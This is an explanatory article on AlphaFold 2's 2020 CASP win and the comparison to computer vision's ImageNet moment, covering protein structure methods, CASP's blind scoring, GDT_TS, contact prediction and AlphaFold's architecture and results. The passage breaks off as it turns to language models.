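# AlphaFold as Biology's "ImageNet Moment": The Comparison and Its Effects on Protein Science

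## Protein structures, the CASP contest and ImageNet

AlphaFold is a series of artificial intelligence programs from Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In November 2020 the second version, AlphaFold 2, won CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blind contest that biologists had held every two years since 1994. About two thirds of its predictions were close enough to count as competitive with laboratory results. John Moult, who founded the contest, said that the problem was "in some sense" solved.

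Commentators soon called the result biology's "ImageNet moment". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 to 2017 researchers ran a yearly image-recognition contest on part of it. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest by a wide margin, and within a few years computer vision researchers had turned to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Comparing AlphaFold 2 to AlexNet implies that something similar happened in the study of proteins.

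### Why the shape of a protein matters

Proteins do most of the chemical and mechanical work in a cell. Each starts as a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and almost all organisms use the same 20 kinds. Biochemists call each link in the chain a residue. A gene encodes the order of the amino acids, using three DNA letters for each one (ATG, for instance, stands for methionine). The residues in the finished chain attract and repel one another and the water around them, and most small proteins fold into a particular compact shape within milliseconds to seconds.

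The idea that a protein's sequence determines its shape goes back to 1961, when Christian Anfinsen and colleagues showed that an unfolded protein could refold into its working form on its own. The rule has "important exceptions", as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021) notes, but it suggested that a computer could in principle predict a protein's shape from its sequence, a task called protein structure prediction. Many scientists also call this task protein folding, although strictly speaking that term means the physical process by which the chain reaches its shape.

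Trying every possible shape is not a practical way to find a protein's structure. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) repeat an old calculation by the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal showing that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible conformations. Checking them all would take longer than the age of the universe, even at 10¹³ per second.

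Biologists want to know a protein's shape because it governs what the protein can bind to, and most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a protein. Hill and Stein illustrate this with HIV-1 protease, an enzyme that the AIDS virus needs to replicate. Early in the epidemic, experiments showed that the virus could not infect cells when mutations disabled the enzyme, so the enzyme was an obvious drug target. In 1989, structural biologists reported its shape, which included a well-defined pocket. Chemists designed molecules to fit the pocket and block the enzyme, and in 1995 the US regulator approved the first such drug, saquinavir. Six years was unusually quick, since drug development typically takes 10 to 15, and the regulator had sped up its reviews because of the emergency. The structure helped chemists find and refine the molecule, but it did not shorten the animal studies and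 clinical trials that followed.

### How laboratories determine a structure

Proteins are too small to see with an optical microscope, so structural biologists determine their shapes indirectly. The oldest of the main methods is X-ray crystallography. Researchers get cells to make the protein in quantity, purify it and coax it into forming a crystal, where an enormous number of copies line up in a regular lattice. They then fire X-rays at the crystal. Electrons in the atoms scatter the X-rays, the scattered waves reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others, and a detector records the resulting pattern of spots. A computer can use this pattern to calculate a map of where the electrons are, and the crystallographer fits the amino-acid chain into the map.

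Calculating a protein's structure from X-ray data requires the phase of each scattered wave (where the crests fall) as well as its strength, but the detector records only the strength. One common solution, molecular replacement, takes approximate phases from the known structure of a similar protein. Without a good enough starting model, a project can stall for years. Andrei Lupas's group at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology had X-ray data for one membrane receptor but could not determine its structure for almost a decade, as Lupas, Pereira and colleagues recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

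Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) needs no crystal. The researcher freezes a thin film of protein solution so fast that the water turns glassy instead of forming ice crystals, then images it with an electron beam. Each picture shows many copies of the molecule, faintly and from different angles. Software sorts images of these copies by orientation and combines a large number of them into a three-dimensional map. The researcher then builds the protein chain into the map, as in crystallography. The instruments cost millions of dollars, and before improvements in the 2010s they generally gave coarser structures than crystallography did. Researchers can also use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to work out distances between atoms from their behaviour in a strong magnetic field.

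Hill and Stein estimate that determining a single protein structure takes months to years and costs on the order of $100,000 or more, depending on the method and how difficult the protein is to work with.

The results go into the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive that dates from 1971, according to PDBj's *PDB Reaches a New Milestone*. Since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit a structure there to publish it. RCSB PDB (2026), the archive's American branch, counted 260,724 entries on 1 October 2026. X-ray work accounted for about 80 per cent of them, electron microscopy for 14 per cent and NMR for most of the rest. Electron microscopy's share is growing fast. It accounted for 45.3 per cent of new deposits in 2025, compared with 53.1 per cent for X-ray work, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*.

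A protein can have many entries, because laboratories often solve the same protein repeatedly, for example with different drugs bound to it. Hill and Stein count around 130,000 unique protein structures.

### Far more sequences than structures

Reading a protein's sequence is cheap by comparison. A laboratory sequences the DNA and translates the genes, and the cost of sequencing fell dramatically from the mid-2000s. The number of sequences available to biologists depends on the catalogue and the date. The January 2026 release of UniProtKB, the main annotated database, contained 203 million entries, and its companion archive UniParc contained about 1.05 billion, according to DDBJ (2026), the Japanese DNA database. *Now Available* (NCBI, 2026) reports that RefSeq, a separate American collection, had 495 million protein records at the end of August. The UniProtKB figure also depends partly on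 policy. UniProt (2025) announced a new procedure for choosing which sets of proteins represent each sequenced species, and warned that this would change the database's size.

On any of these counts, fewer than one in a thousand known proteins has an experimental structure. The proportion is higher, but still low, among the proteins biologists care most about. Swiss-Prot, the hand-curated part of UniProtKB, covers some 570,000 proteins, including nearly all human ones. Hill and Stein found that only 8 per cent of the proteins in Swiss-Prot had an experimental structure before AlphaFold's predictions came out.

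At 100,000 dollars each, 200 million structures would cost 20 trillion dollars. Nobody would need to solve them all, because proteins with a common ancestor tend to keep much the same fold even after their sequences have diverged widely. For decades, the most reliable way to predict a protein's structure was to use a related protein's structure from the PDB as a template, and proteins with no such relative were harder to predict.

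### How a CASP round works

By the early 1990s several groups were reporting that they could predict structures, but their methods gave disappointing results when other people used them. Lupas and colleagues describe a suspicion of "postdiction", meaning that some predictors already knew the answer. In 1994 a group of scientists around Moult, at the University of Maryland, set up CASP to rule this out. The contest relies on the delay before a new structure becomes public. By Hill and Stein's figures, a structure typically reaches the PDB 11 months after the experimenters collect their data, and the archive then keeps it confidential for about five more months, usually until a journal publishes the paper. During this delay, predictors can be tested on structures that have been solved, or soon will be, but that they cannot look up.

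A CASP round starts when experimenters offer protein structures as modelling targets. In 2026, for the seventeenth round, anyone about to solve a suitable structure could offer it through a web form, by email or by ticking a box when depositing it in the PDB. The organisers replied within three days, and if they accepted, CASP (2026) asked the provider to block public access to any information about the protein's structure. That ruled out papers, preprints, conference material and release by the PDB until the modelling was over. In return, CASP invites providers to co-author a paper on the targets. Providers supplied 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds.

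CASP's organisers choose targets that are hard to predict. Their rule of thumb in the 2026 call for targets was that a protein is probably not worth using if AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 version, models it well. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* noted that targets were also difficult in earlier rounds, and that a newly solved structure picked at random from the PDB would on average be easier to predict than most of them. An average CASP score therefore probably understates how well a method predicts ordinary proteins.

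Next the organisers publish the sequences, a few each working day from late April to the end of July. Contestants enter on one of two tracks, defined in CASP's *Registration Instructions*. A "server" is a program that receives each sequence and must return its models within 72 hours without human help. A regular group usually has two weeks and may use any mixture of software and human judgement. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, each team may submit up to five models of a target, along with an estimate of each model's accuracy at every residue. For proteins that work as assemblies of several chains, the organisers first withhold the number of copies of each chain, then set the target again with that number included.

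In the 2024 round, more than 100 research groups submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 targets. Partway through the 2026 season, CASP (2026) listed 269 registered groups, 74 of them servers, and nearly 26,000 submissions.

Once the experimental coordinates arrive, independent assessors compare the models with them. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the part of the contest they judge and forbids contestants to contact them directly. The contest is blind on both sides, because the assessors see only group numbers. In 2020 they knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427 and learned later who had made it. Assessors may add new measures of accuracy, but where possible they also apply those of the previous round, so that a change in measures is not mistaken for progress. The scientific advisory board includes prominent competitors, among them John Jumper of DeepMind and David Baker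 of the University of Washington, but other people do the judging.

Each CASP round ends with a conference and a special issue of a journal, and only groups that have written up their methods can give talks. The 2026 meeting took place in Rome. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single-chain prediction, as 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*.

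### The GDT_TS score

Assessors use several measures, but the one that made the headlines in 2020 is the global distance test total score, GDT_TS. It works on one atom per residue, the central carbon known as the Cα, and so traces the backbone of the chain and ignores the side groups that stick out from it. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one, adjusting the fit repeatedly, and measures how far each predicted Cα lies from its true position. It then counts the percentage of residues that fall within four distances, in ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring Cα atoms in a chain sit about 3.8 Å apart. The score is the average of the four percentages:

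GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Here Pn is the percentage of residues within n ångströms of the experimental position. If 60 per cent of a model's residues lie within 1 Å, 80 per cent within 2 Å, 95 per cent within 4 Å and all within 8 Å, the four percentages add up to 335 and the score is their average, 83.75.

Because each distance includes the shorter ones, the formula in effect gives partial credit. A residue within 1 Å counts towards all four percentages and gets full credit. A residue gets three quarters of the credit if it is between 1 and 2 Å away, half if it is between 2 and 4 Å away, and a quarter if it is between 4 and 8 Å away. A residue more than 8 Å away gets no credit, however far away it is.

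That last property is the reason to prefer GDT_TS to the older root-mean-square deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance. Suppose a model of a 100-residue protein places 90 residues perfectly but puts a loose tail of ten residues 30 Å out of position. With the 90 correct residues held in place, the root-mean-square deviation is about 9.5 Å, which suggests a poor model, even though its GDT_TS is 90.

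The same tolerance means that quite different models can get the same score. A prediction with 60 per cent of its residues within 1 Å and the rest within 2 Å also scores 90. It has no gross errors, but two fifths of it is slightly off. Someone designing a drug would want to know which kind of model they had, and whether the errors fell in the binding pocket.

According to Lupas and colleagues, a score around 20 means the model is largely random, around 50 means the overall path of the chain is right, and around 70 means the model is accurate both overall and locally. Above 80, the finer details are increasingly correct too. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* is a little stricter in the middle of the scale, taking 70 to indicate only the correct overall arrangement. It associates 90 with correct atomic detail, including side chains, but this is a rule drawn from experience, since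 the score does not measure side chains.

The sources differ on what score makes a prediction as good as an experiment. The CASP organisers' summary treats scores above 90 as competitive with experiment in backbone accuracy, and Hill and Stein report that assessors had long used that threshold. Lupas and colleagues put the threshold at 95, as does *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Nobody expects a score of 100, because the experimental structure has its own errors and artefacts, which an exact match would have to reproduce. The choice of threshold matters for AlphaFold 2 because its median score in 2020 was 92.4, which falls between the two.

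### ImageNet and its contest

ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li, Jia Deng and colleagues introduced in 2009, began as an attempt to collect pictures for most English nouns. They took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a whippet is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. By August 2014 the collection had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories.

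ImageNet's makers found candidate pictures by searching for the name of each category on several image search engines. They also added words from the broader category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Checking the results required people, far more than a laboratory employs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a definition and a set of pictures, and marked the pictures that showed the thing defined.

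Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so several of them voted on each picture. Harder categories needed more votes, and identifying a Burmese cat might take five people, while identifying a cat of any kind is easy. For every category, the team first had at least ten workers judge a sample of pictures to estimate how reliable a given level of agreement was. It then collected votes on each remaining picture until confidence passed a set threshold. Separate judges checked 80 categories and found 99.7 per cent of the labels correct.

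The contest, officially the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, used only part of the ImageNet collection. Its main task had 1,000 categories, none of them a subdivision of another, and from 2012 these included 120 breeds of dog. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled pictures for training and another 50,000 for checking their progress. They then ran their programs on 100,000 new pictures that had never been in the public collection, and sent their answers to a server that held the labels. From the second year on, the organisers never released the test labels, so entrants worked without seeing the correct answers, as they do in CASP. ImageNet's organisers paid crowd workers to provide those answers, which took a few clicks each, while CASP gets them from laboratories that had their own reasons for doing the experiments.

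Each picture has one correct label, even if it shows several things, such as a dog on a sofa, so the contest let a program name five categories per picture. The top-5 error is the percentage of test pictures for which the correct label is not among the five. A program that misses 5,000 of the 100,000 pictures has a top-5 error of 5 per cent, which is roughly what a trained person manages, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The winning error fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 2.25 per cent in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. Unlike with GDT_TS, a lower number is better, and scores on the two scales cannot be converted into each other.

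People use the name ImageNet for both the collection and the contest. Another textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), warns that this causes confusion, since the contest's data differ significantly from the larger database. *Introduction to Computer Vision* holds that a shared competition drives progress and that a big labelled dataset alone does not. Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the competition, give more of the credit to the amount of data, which they argue made new kinds of algorithm possible. Which account is right matters to a funder deciding whether to pay for contests or for data.

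The phrase "ImageNet moment" refers to what happened in 2012 and just after, rather than to the collection or the contest itself. It means the point at which deep learning visibly overtakes a field's established methods and the field changes course.

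## How AlphaFold 2 came about and how large the 2020 gain was

Deep learning was changing protein structure prediction before AlphaFold 2. Several groups were using it by 2018, and much of their networks' input was based on an idea about evolution from the early 1990s.

### What related sequences reveal

To predict a protein's structure, researchers usually start by collecting the sequences of related proteins, such as versions of the same protein from other species. A program then arranges them into a multiple sequence alignment, with one sequence per row and matching residues in the same column. Related proteins have much the same fold, so the alignment shows mutations that left the fold largely unchanged.

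Some of these mutations come in pairs. Suppose two residues touch in the folded protein and attract each other because they carry opposite charges. A mutation that flips one charge would make them repel each other, but a second mutation that flips the other charge would restore the attraction. If this has happened often enough, the two columns of the alignment vary together, even when the residues sit far apart along the chain. Biologists call this coevolution. A program that finds such columns can list the pairs of residues that probably touch, known as contacts. With enough correct contacts, it can work out the fold, much as researchers do from distances between atoms in NMR.

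Researchers first proposed predicting contacts this way in 1994, and CASP added a category for it in 1996, but progress soon stopped. From 2000 to 2014, only around 20 per cent of the long-range contacts that programs predicted most confidently were real, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' report on the 2020 round. Accuracy stayed at that level even though the number of known sequences had grown enormously.

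The early programs compared two columns at a time. As Lupas and colleagues explain, this could not separate direct correlations from indirect ones. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may vary together without touching. From around 2010, a method called direct coupling analysis dealt with this by considering all the pairs at once. In its usual form, it assigns a probability to every possible sequence of n residues:

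P(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) ∝ exp( Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) )

Here aᵢ is the amino acid at position i, hᵢ is that position's preference for each amino acid, and Jᵢⱼ is the direct coupling between positions i and j. The program adjusts h and J until the formula reproduces the patterns in the alignment. If the A–B and B–C couplings already explain why A and C vary together, the A–C coupling can stay near zero. The pairs of positions with the strongest couplings are the predicted contacts.

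The method needs many sequences. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions, and each pair has 400 possible combinations of amino acids, so J alone contains nearly two million numbers. Many proteins have too few known relatives to estimate these numbers well. Even so, CASP's figures show that the best program's accuracy rose from 27 per cent in 2014 to 47 per cent in 2016. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attributed the gain to better statistical methods.

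### Contact maps as images

In 2016, Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago tried a different way to improve contact prediction, using a type of neural network borrowed from image recognition (Wang, Sun and colleagues, *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*). They represented a protein's contacts as a square grid with one row and one column per residue, and marked a cell if the two residues lay within 8 Å of each other. Predicting the contacts then resembles labelling each pixel of a photograph.

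The Xu group used a residual network, which has shortcuts that carry information past some of the layers. The shortcuts make it practical to train a network with dozens of layers, and such networks had done very well in image-recognition contests in 2015. Earlier neural networks for contact prediction often had only two layers. The first part of the Xu group's network ran along the chain and summarised the surroundings of each residue. The program then combined these summaries for every pair of residues, added the couplings from coevolution, and passed the resulting grid to the second part, which calculated the probability of each contact.

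Unlike direct coupling analysis, a network can use the patterns that contacts form. When two strands of a protein lie side by side, for instance, their contacts make a diagonal line across the grid. A network trained on many solved structures can fill in a gap in such a line, even if the coevolution signal for that pair of residues is weak. The analogy with photographs was limited because programmers often resize photographs to a standard size, which is impossible with a protein, and because fewer than 2 per cent of the cells in the grid are contacts.

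Wang and colleagues tested the network on 105 targets from the 2014 CASP round. For each protein they took as many long-range predictions as it had residues, and 55 per cent were correct. The figure was 35 per cent for the program that had won the 2014 contact category and 23 per cent for a program that used couplings alone. They then built three-dimensional models from the contacts for 579 proteins, including the CASP targets. The best of five models had the right fold for 203 proteins, compared with 79 and 62 for the two older programs.

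Most of these tests used structures that were already public, so they were weaker evidence than a CASP result. But the group's web server also folded five proteins with new folds in CAMEO, an automated blind benchmark. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, who develops structure prediction methods, later described the work as the closest his field had come to an ImageNet moment.

### AlphaFold 1 and distances

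By the 2018 round, several groups had moved from predicting contacts to predicting distances. Distances carry more information than yes-or-no contacts because they also describe residues that are near each other but not touching. DeepMind's first entry, AlphaFold 1, took this approach. It used a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a grid, to estimate the probability of each range of distances for every pair of residues. Researchers call the resulting grid of probabilities a distogram.

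AlphaFold 1 still needed a separate step to build the protein's structure. It converted the probabilities into a score that was lowest when the residues sat at their most probable distances. The score also took account of predicted angles in the backbone. AlphaFold 1 then changed the shape of the chain in small steps, each lowering the score, until it found no further improvement.

AlphaFold 1 won the contest, though not by an enormous margin. It produced the best model for only about a third of the targets, and Lupas and colleagues call its performance "more incremental than transformational". The whole field improved a lot that year. The accuracy of the best contact predictor rose to 70 per cent, and the average score of the best models for the hardest proteins from 52.9 to 65.7, according to CASP. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that DeepMind had built directly on ideas from the CASP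 community.

AlQuraishi points out that when a network predicts distances first, those distances may contradict one another. A network might place A 5 Å from B, B 5 Å from C and A 20 Å from C, which no three points in space can satisfy. The later step then has to find a compromise. The network also never learns from mistakes in the finished structure, because its training only rewards accurate distances.

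### How AlphaFold 2 works

For 2020, DeepMind's team replaced the system with an entirely new one. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a single network that takes in related sequences and produces the coordinates of the atoms. Training can therefore adjust every part of the network to reduce the error in the final structure, an approach called end-to-end learning. AlQuraishi had built an end-to-end predictor a few years earlier, as had John Ingraham and colleagues, but neither predictor used as much evolutionary information or could compete with the leading methods.

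AlphaFold 2 starts by searching sequence databases for relatives of the protein and aligning them. One of these databases, which the team built for the purpose, covered 2.2 billion sequences. The program also searches the PDB for a few related structures to use as templates, but it can work without any.

The network stores its intermediate results in two tables. The alignment table has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The pair table is a square grid with a cell for each pair of residues. Each cell in both tables contains a list of numbers, which the network revises repeatedly.

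This revision happens in the Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks. Each block combines the columns for residues i and j across all the sequences and adds the result to cell (i, j) of the pair table, which is how coevolution enters the calculation. Earlier programs received a summary of the couplings from separate software, but AlphaFold 2 works directly on the aligned sequences, so it may pick up patterns that involve more than two residues at a time.

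Next, the network updates the pair table in triangles. Any three residues i, j and k must obey a basic rule of geometry:

d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k)

The distance from i to k can't exceed the distance from i to j plus the distance from j to k. So for every possible j, the network uses the cells for i and j and for j and k to revise the cell for i and k. This design doesn't guarantee that the numbers satisfy the rule, but it makes it easier for the network to learn to satisfy it.

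The network also passes information from the pair table back to the alignment using attention, an operation that came from language processing. Attention calculates how relevant each item in a list is to each of the others, then updates each item with a weighted mixture of the rest. The pair table shifts these weights so that a residue draws more on those the network already places nearby. Attention can connect any two positions in one step, whereas convolutional filters mix neighbouring cells.

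The structure module follows the Evoformer and builds the protein structure. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid piece that can move and turn independently. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves them into position over several rounds. It does not keep neighbouring residues joined during these rounds, so it can move one without dragging the rest of the chain along. This makes it easier to correct all parts of the structure at once. The module also predicts the angles of the side chains. A conventional physics program then repairs any impossible bonds and clashes between atoms.

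To measure errors during training, the software lines up one residue of the predicted structure with the same residue of the real one and checks how far off all the atoms are. It repeats this for every residue and averages the results, with a cap on large errors. This measure can tell a protein from its mirror image, which a measure based on distances alone could not do because the two have identical internal distances.

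The network then feeds its results back in and repeats the whole process, which the team calls recycling. Four passes through 48 blocks gave the team 192 points at which to inspect the predicted structure. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the network found the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the structure several times and needed nearly all the passes.

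AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy for each residue on a scale from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. It predicts a score that measures how well distances within the predicted structure match those in the experimental one, so it does not depend on how the two structures are aligned. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.76. The team used pLDDT to choose between models in the contest.

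### Training, and which parts mattered

DeepMind trained the network on PDB structures released up to the end of April 2018, two years before the contest. The software cut each chain to a stretch of 256 residues and showed the network about 10 million such examples. This took around a week on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, followed by another four days on longer stretches. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company's announcement of the result, puts the total at the equivalent of roughly 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks, which was modest for a large AI model even then.

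The team also trained on proteins whose structures nobody had determined. They used a trained network to predict the structures of about 356,000 varied sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. Then they trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from these predictions and one quarter from the PDB. The new network received only part of each alignment, so it had to learn to reach the old network's answers from less information. The team also hid some of the residues in the alignments and trained the network to fill them in.

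Jumper and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell. They concluded that many components contributed. Recycling and training on the network's own predictions both helped markedly, although training on PDB structures alone was enough to reach high accuracy. The network still worked when either of its two kinds of triangle update was removed, but it was more accurate with both. The final physics program made no difference to the GDT_TS score. During the contest, the team ran each prediction several times with different samples of the alignment. It later found that a single run was about as accurate and eight times faster.

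The supply of sequences also mattered, but mostly for a few proteins. Two of the databases consisted largely of sequences from environmental samples such as soil and seawater. When the team left out one of them, the average CASP score fell by 0.4 points. It fell by 0.7 without the other and by 6.1 without both. Even without both, most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points. This seems to be because accuracy dropped substantially when the alignment contained fewer than about 30 sequences, while adding more sequences beyond 100 brought only small gains.

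Kryshtafovych and colleagues saw no such drop among the hardest targets of the 2020 contest, where models based on few sequences were as good as the others. Jumper and colleagues tested thousands of proteins, so their result is the better guide. The two results are compatible, though, since AlphaFold 2 predicted some proteins in the larger test very accurately from a single sequence.

### The best scores by round

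Published summaries of CASP's history often mix scores for all the targets in a round with scores for only the hardest class, free modelling, which consists of proteins that resemble no known structure. For example, AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) reports AlphaFold 2's median as 92.4 for all targets and 87.0 for the hardest, then gives earlier bests of under 60 in 2018 and around 40 in 2016 without saying which targets they cover. The earlier scores fit the hardest class, since Lupas and colleagues give almost the same figures for hard targets, and Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* puts the best median across all targets at about 60 as early as 2002.

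| Round | Score (GDT_TS) | Targets covered | What the score measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | All | Highest median of any group | Guinness World Records |
| 2002 | About 60 | All | Highest median of any group | Guinness World Records |
| 2016 | Around 40 | Hardest class (inferred) | Best result, measure not stated | AIhub |
| 2016 | 52.9 | Hardest class | Average of the best models from all groups | CASP |
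| 2018 | Under 60 | Hardest class (inferred) | Best result, measure not stated | AIhub |
| 2018 | 65.7 | Hardest class | Average of the best models from all groups | CASP |
| 2020 | 87.0 | Hardest class | AlphaFold 2's median | DeepMind |
| 2020 | 92.4 | All | AlphaFold 2's median | DeepMind |

CASP's averages for 2016 and 2018 are higher than AIhub's figures partly because CASP's use the best model of each protein from any group, and no single group produced the best model for every protein. The 1994 score must have been calculated later, because CASP only introduced GDT_TS in its third round.

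Between 2016 and 2020, accuracy on the hardest class of targets rose by about 47 points, and more than a third of that gain had already happened by 2018. Across all targets the rise was probably nearer 30 points, since Guinness World Records reports that the best median stagnated at around 60 after 2002. Easy targets had less room for improvement because templates already worked well for them. Comparing 40 in 2016 with 92.4 in 2020 gives a misleading gain of 52 points, because the first score is for the hardest class alone and the second is for all targets.

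### The 2020 results in detail

In the 2020 round, 97 research groups tested 215 methods. Assessors divided larger proteins into parts, called domains, where this made sense, which gave them 96 units to score. AlphaFold 2 scored above 70 on 87 of the 92 domains it predicted, and above 90 on 58 of them, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*. These counts use the best of its five models for each domain.

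AlQuraishi counted 97 targets and found that AlphaFold 2 had the best model for 88 of them. It submitted predictions for only 93, so other groups beat it on about five. Kryshtafovych and colleagues counted four such targets.

AlQuraishi also looked at how the errors were distributed, measuring them by root-mean-square deviation. The table lists shares of AlphaFold 2's predictions and the error each share stayed below.

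| Share of predictions | Backbone error (Cα atoms) | Error over all atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 1 Å | 1.5 Å |
| 50 per cent | 1.6 Å | 2.1 Å |
| 75 per cent | 2.5 Å | 3 Å |

Only seven of the 93 predictions had an error above 5 Å over all atoms. Jumper and colleagues report a lower median backbone error, 0.96 Å, because their measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues. The next best group's median on that measure was 2.8 Å, almost three times as large.

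Five predictions scored below 70. According to AlQuraishi, two of those structures came from NMR experiments, and the other three proteins were parts of larger complexes. The two NMR proteins and one of the proteins from a complex had the three lowest scores.

Gaetano Montelione's group, independent of DeepMind, re-examined the NMR measurements. For one protein, T1029, AlphaFold 2's model fitted the measurements better than the published structure did. When the group worked out the structure again, the new version scored 89 for agreement with AlphaFold 2's model. The other protein, T1027, moves between several shapes, and AlphaFold 2 may have predicted one of the less common ones. At least one of the five failures was therefore mainly due to an error in the published structure.

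The third protein, T1047s1, is part of a bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria swim with. Dozens of copies fit together, and part of each copy folds into its neighbour. AlphaFold 2 scored about 50 and placed a long sheet at the wrong angle. Neighbouring copies hold that sheet in position, but CASP had not told the contestants how the copies fitted together, so every group had to model the protein as if it were alone.

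Smaller disagreements also had mixed causes. One assessor examined seven proteins in which the best models differed from the crystal structure over short stretches, 105 residues in total. Of these, 64 were close to a contact between neighbouring molecules in the crystal, which suggests that the crystal had bent the protein slightly. The hardest targets also tended to have the poorest experimental data, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell whether AlphaFold 2 scored a little lower on them because its predictions were worse or because the experimental structures were less accurate.

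CASP ranks groups by the sum of their z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a model beats the average model for the same target. CASP leaves very poor models out of the average and limits how much a group can lose on any one target. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's total was 244.0 and the next group's was 90.8, or about 2.7 standard deviations above average per domain against roughly 1. *Before and after AlphaFold2*, a review, reports that AlphaFold 1 led by 68.3 to 48.2 on the harder targets in 2018. The ratio of the first-place total to the second-place total therefore rose from 1.4 to 2.7, although the two years' totals cover different mixes of targets.

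Z-scores only measure how far a group is ahead of its rivals. Target T1100, the membrane receptor whose structure Lupas and colleagues had long been unable to solve, gives a more practical comparison. AlphaFold 2's model scored around 80 and the next best about 55. The researchers readily solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's model as a starting point for molecular replacement. The other good models had the right overall fold but too many wrong details to be much use for this.

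Easy targets do not explain AlphaFold 2's results in the contest, because the organisers measured the targets' difficulty and found them harder than in the previous few rounds. Jumper and colleagues also checked whether the network worked well on proteins outside CASP. They tested it on 3,144 chains that had entered the PDB after the training data ended and had no close relative in that data, and the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. That is higher than in the contest, but it was measured over whole chains, so it also includes errors in how the domains are positioned relative to each other.

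Human help is another possible explanation for the gain, because DeepMind had entered the track that allows it. The team intervened substantially on three targets. It cut one of them, a viral enzyme of 2,180 residues, into pieces, predicted these separately and used them as templates for the whole, because the network tended to collapse on very long chains. In the contest paper, Jumper and colleagues calculate that the interventions raised the average score by 1.14 points. By the end of the contest, they had improved the automatic system so much that the manual work added only 0.01 points.

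Other groups' best models in 2020 were also clearly better than the best models of 2018, including AlphaFold 1's. Even the automatic servers did about as well as the best groups of any kind had in 2018. The field would have made good progress without DeepMind, so the lead over the second-place group is a better estimate of what AlphaFold 2 contributed than the total improvement since 2018.

### AlQuraishi's forecast

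After the 2018 round, AlQuraishi published a forecast that predictors would get the overall fold right in about four years. He expected a median score between 70 and 90 at the 2022 contest, with a median backbone error of about 4 Å. When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he assumed that it had reached a median score of around 80, two years ahead of his schedule. The actual median was 92.4, with a backbone error of 1.6 Å.

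AlQuraishi says he had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, which would put AlphaFold 2 most of a decade ahead of his forecast. However, he says he never wrote this part of the forecast down in 2018, so it rests on his later recollection. The published part is firmer evidence, and it was about right for the other groups. He judged that the second-placed group was roughly on course for 4 Å by 2022.

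He had also suspected that such accuracy might be impossible without simulating the protein's physics. CASP's organisers had made a similar assumption in 2008, when they added a category for refining models. They thought that learning from known structures could improve predictions only up to a point, and that further gains would require simulating the forces between atoms. In 2020, no refined model came close to what AlphaFold 2 had produced directly, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the assumption was probably wrong.

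## Where the comparison with ImageNet holds and where it fails

Machine learning researchers used the phrase "ImageNet moment" before AlphaFold 2 existed. In 2018 Sebastian Ruder applied it to his own field, natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), in The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*.

Ruder was describing a change in how researchers built language programs. Until then, they had usually started with ready-made lists of numbers that represented single words, and trained the rest of the network from scratch for each task. Three new systems, ELMo, ULMFiT and OpenAI's first GPT model, were first trained to predict words in ordinary text. Researchers could then adapt them to other tasks, such as answering questions or classifying documents, using only hundreds of examples. Computer vision researchers had worked this way for years, taking a network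 trained on ImageNet and adjusting it to recognise whatever they were interested in. Ruder thought language researchers would very likely do the same within a year.

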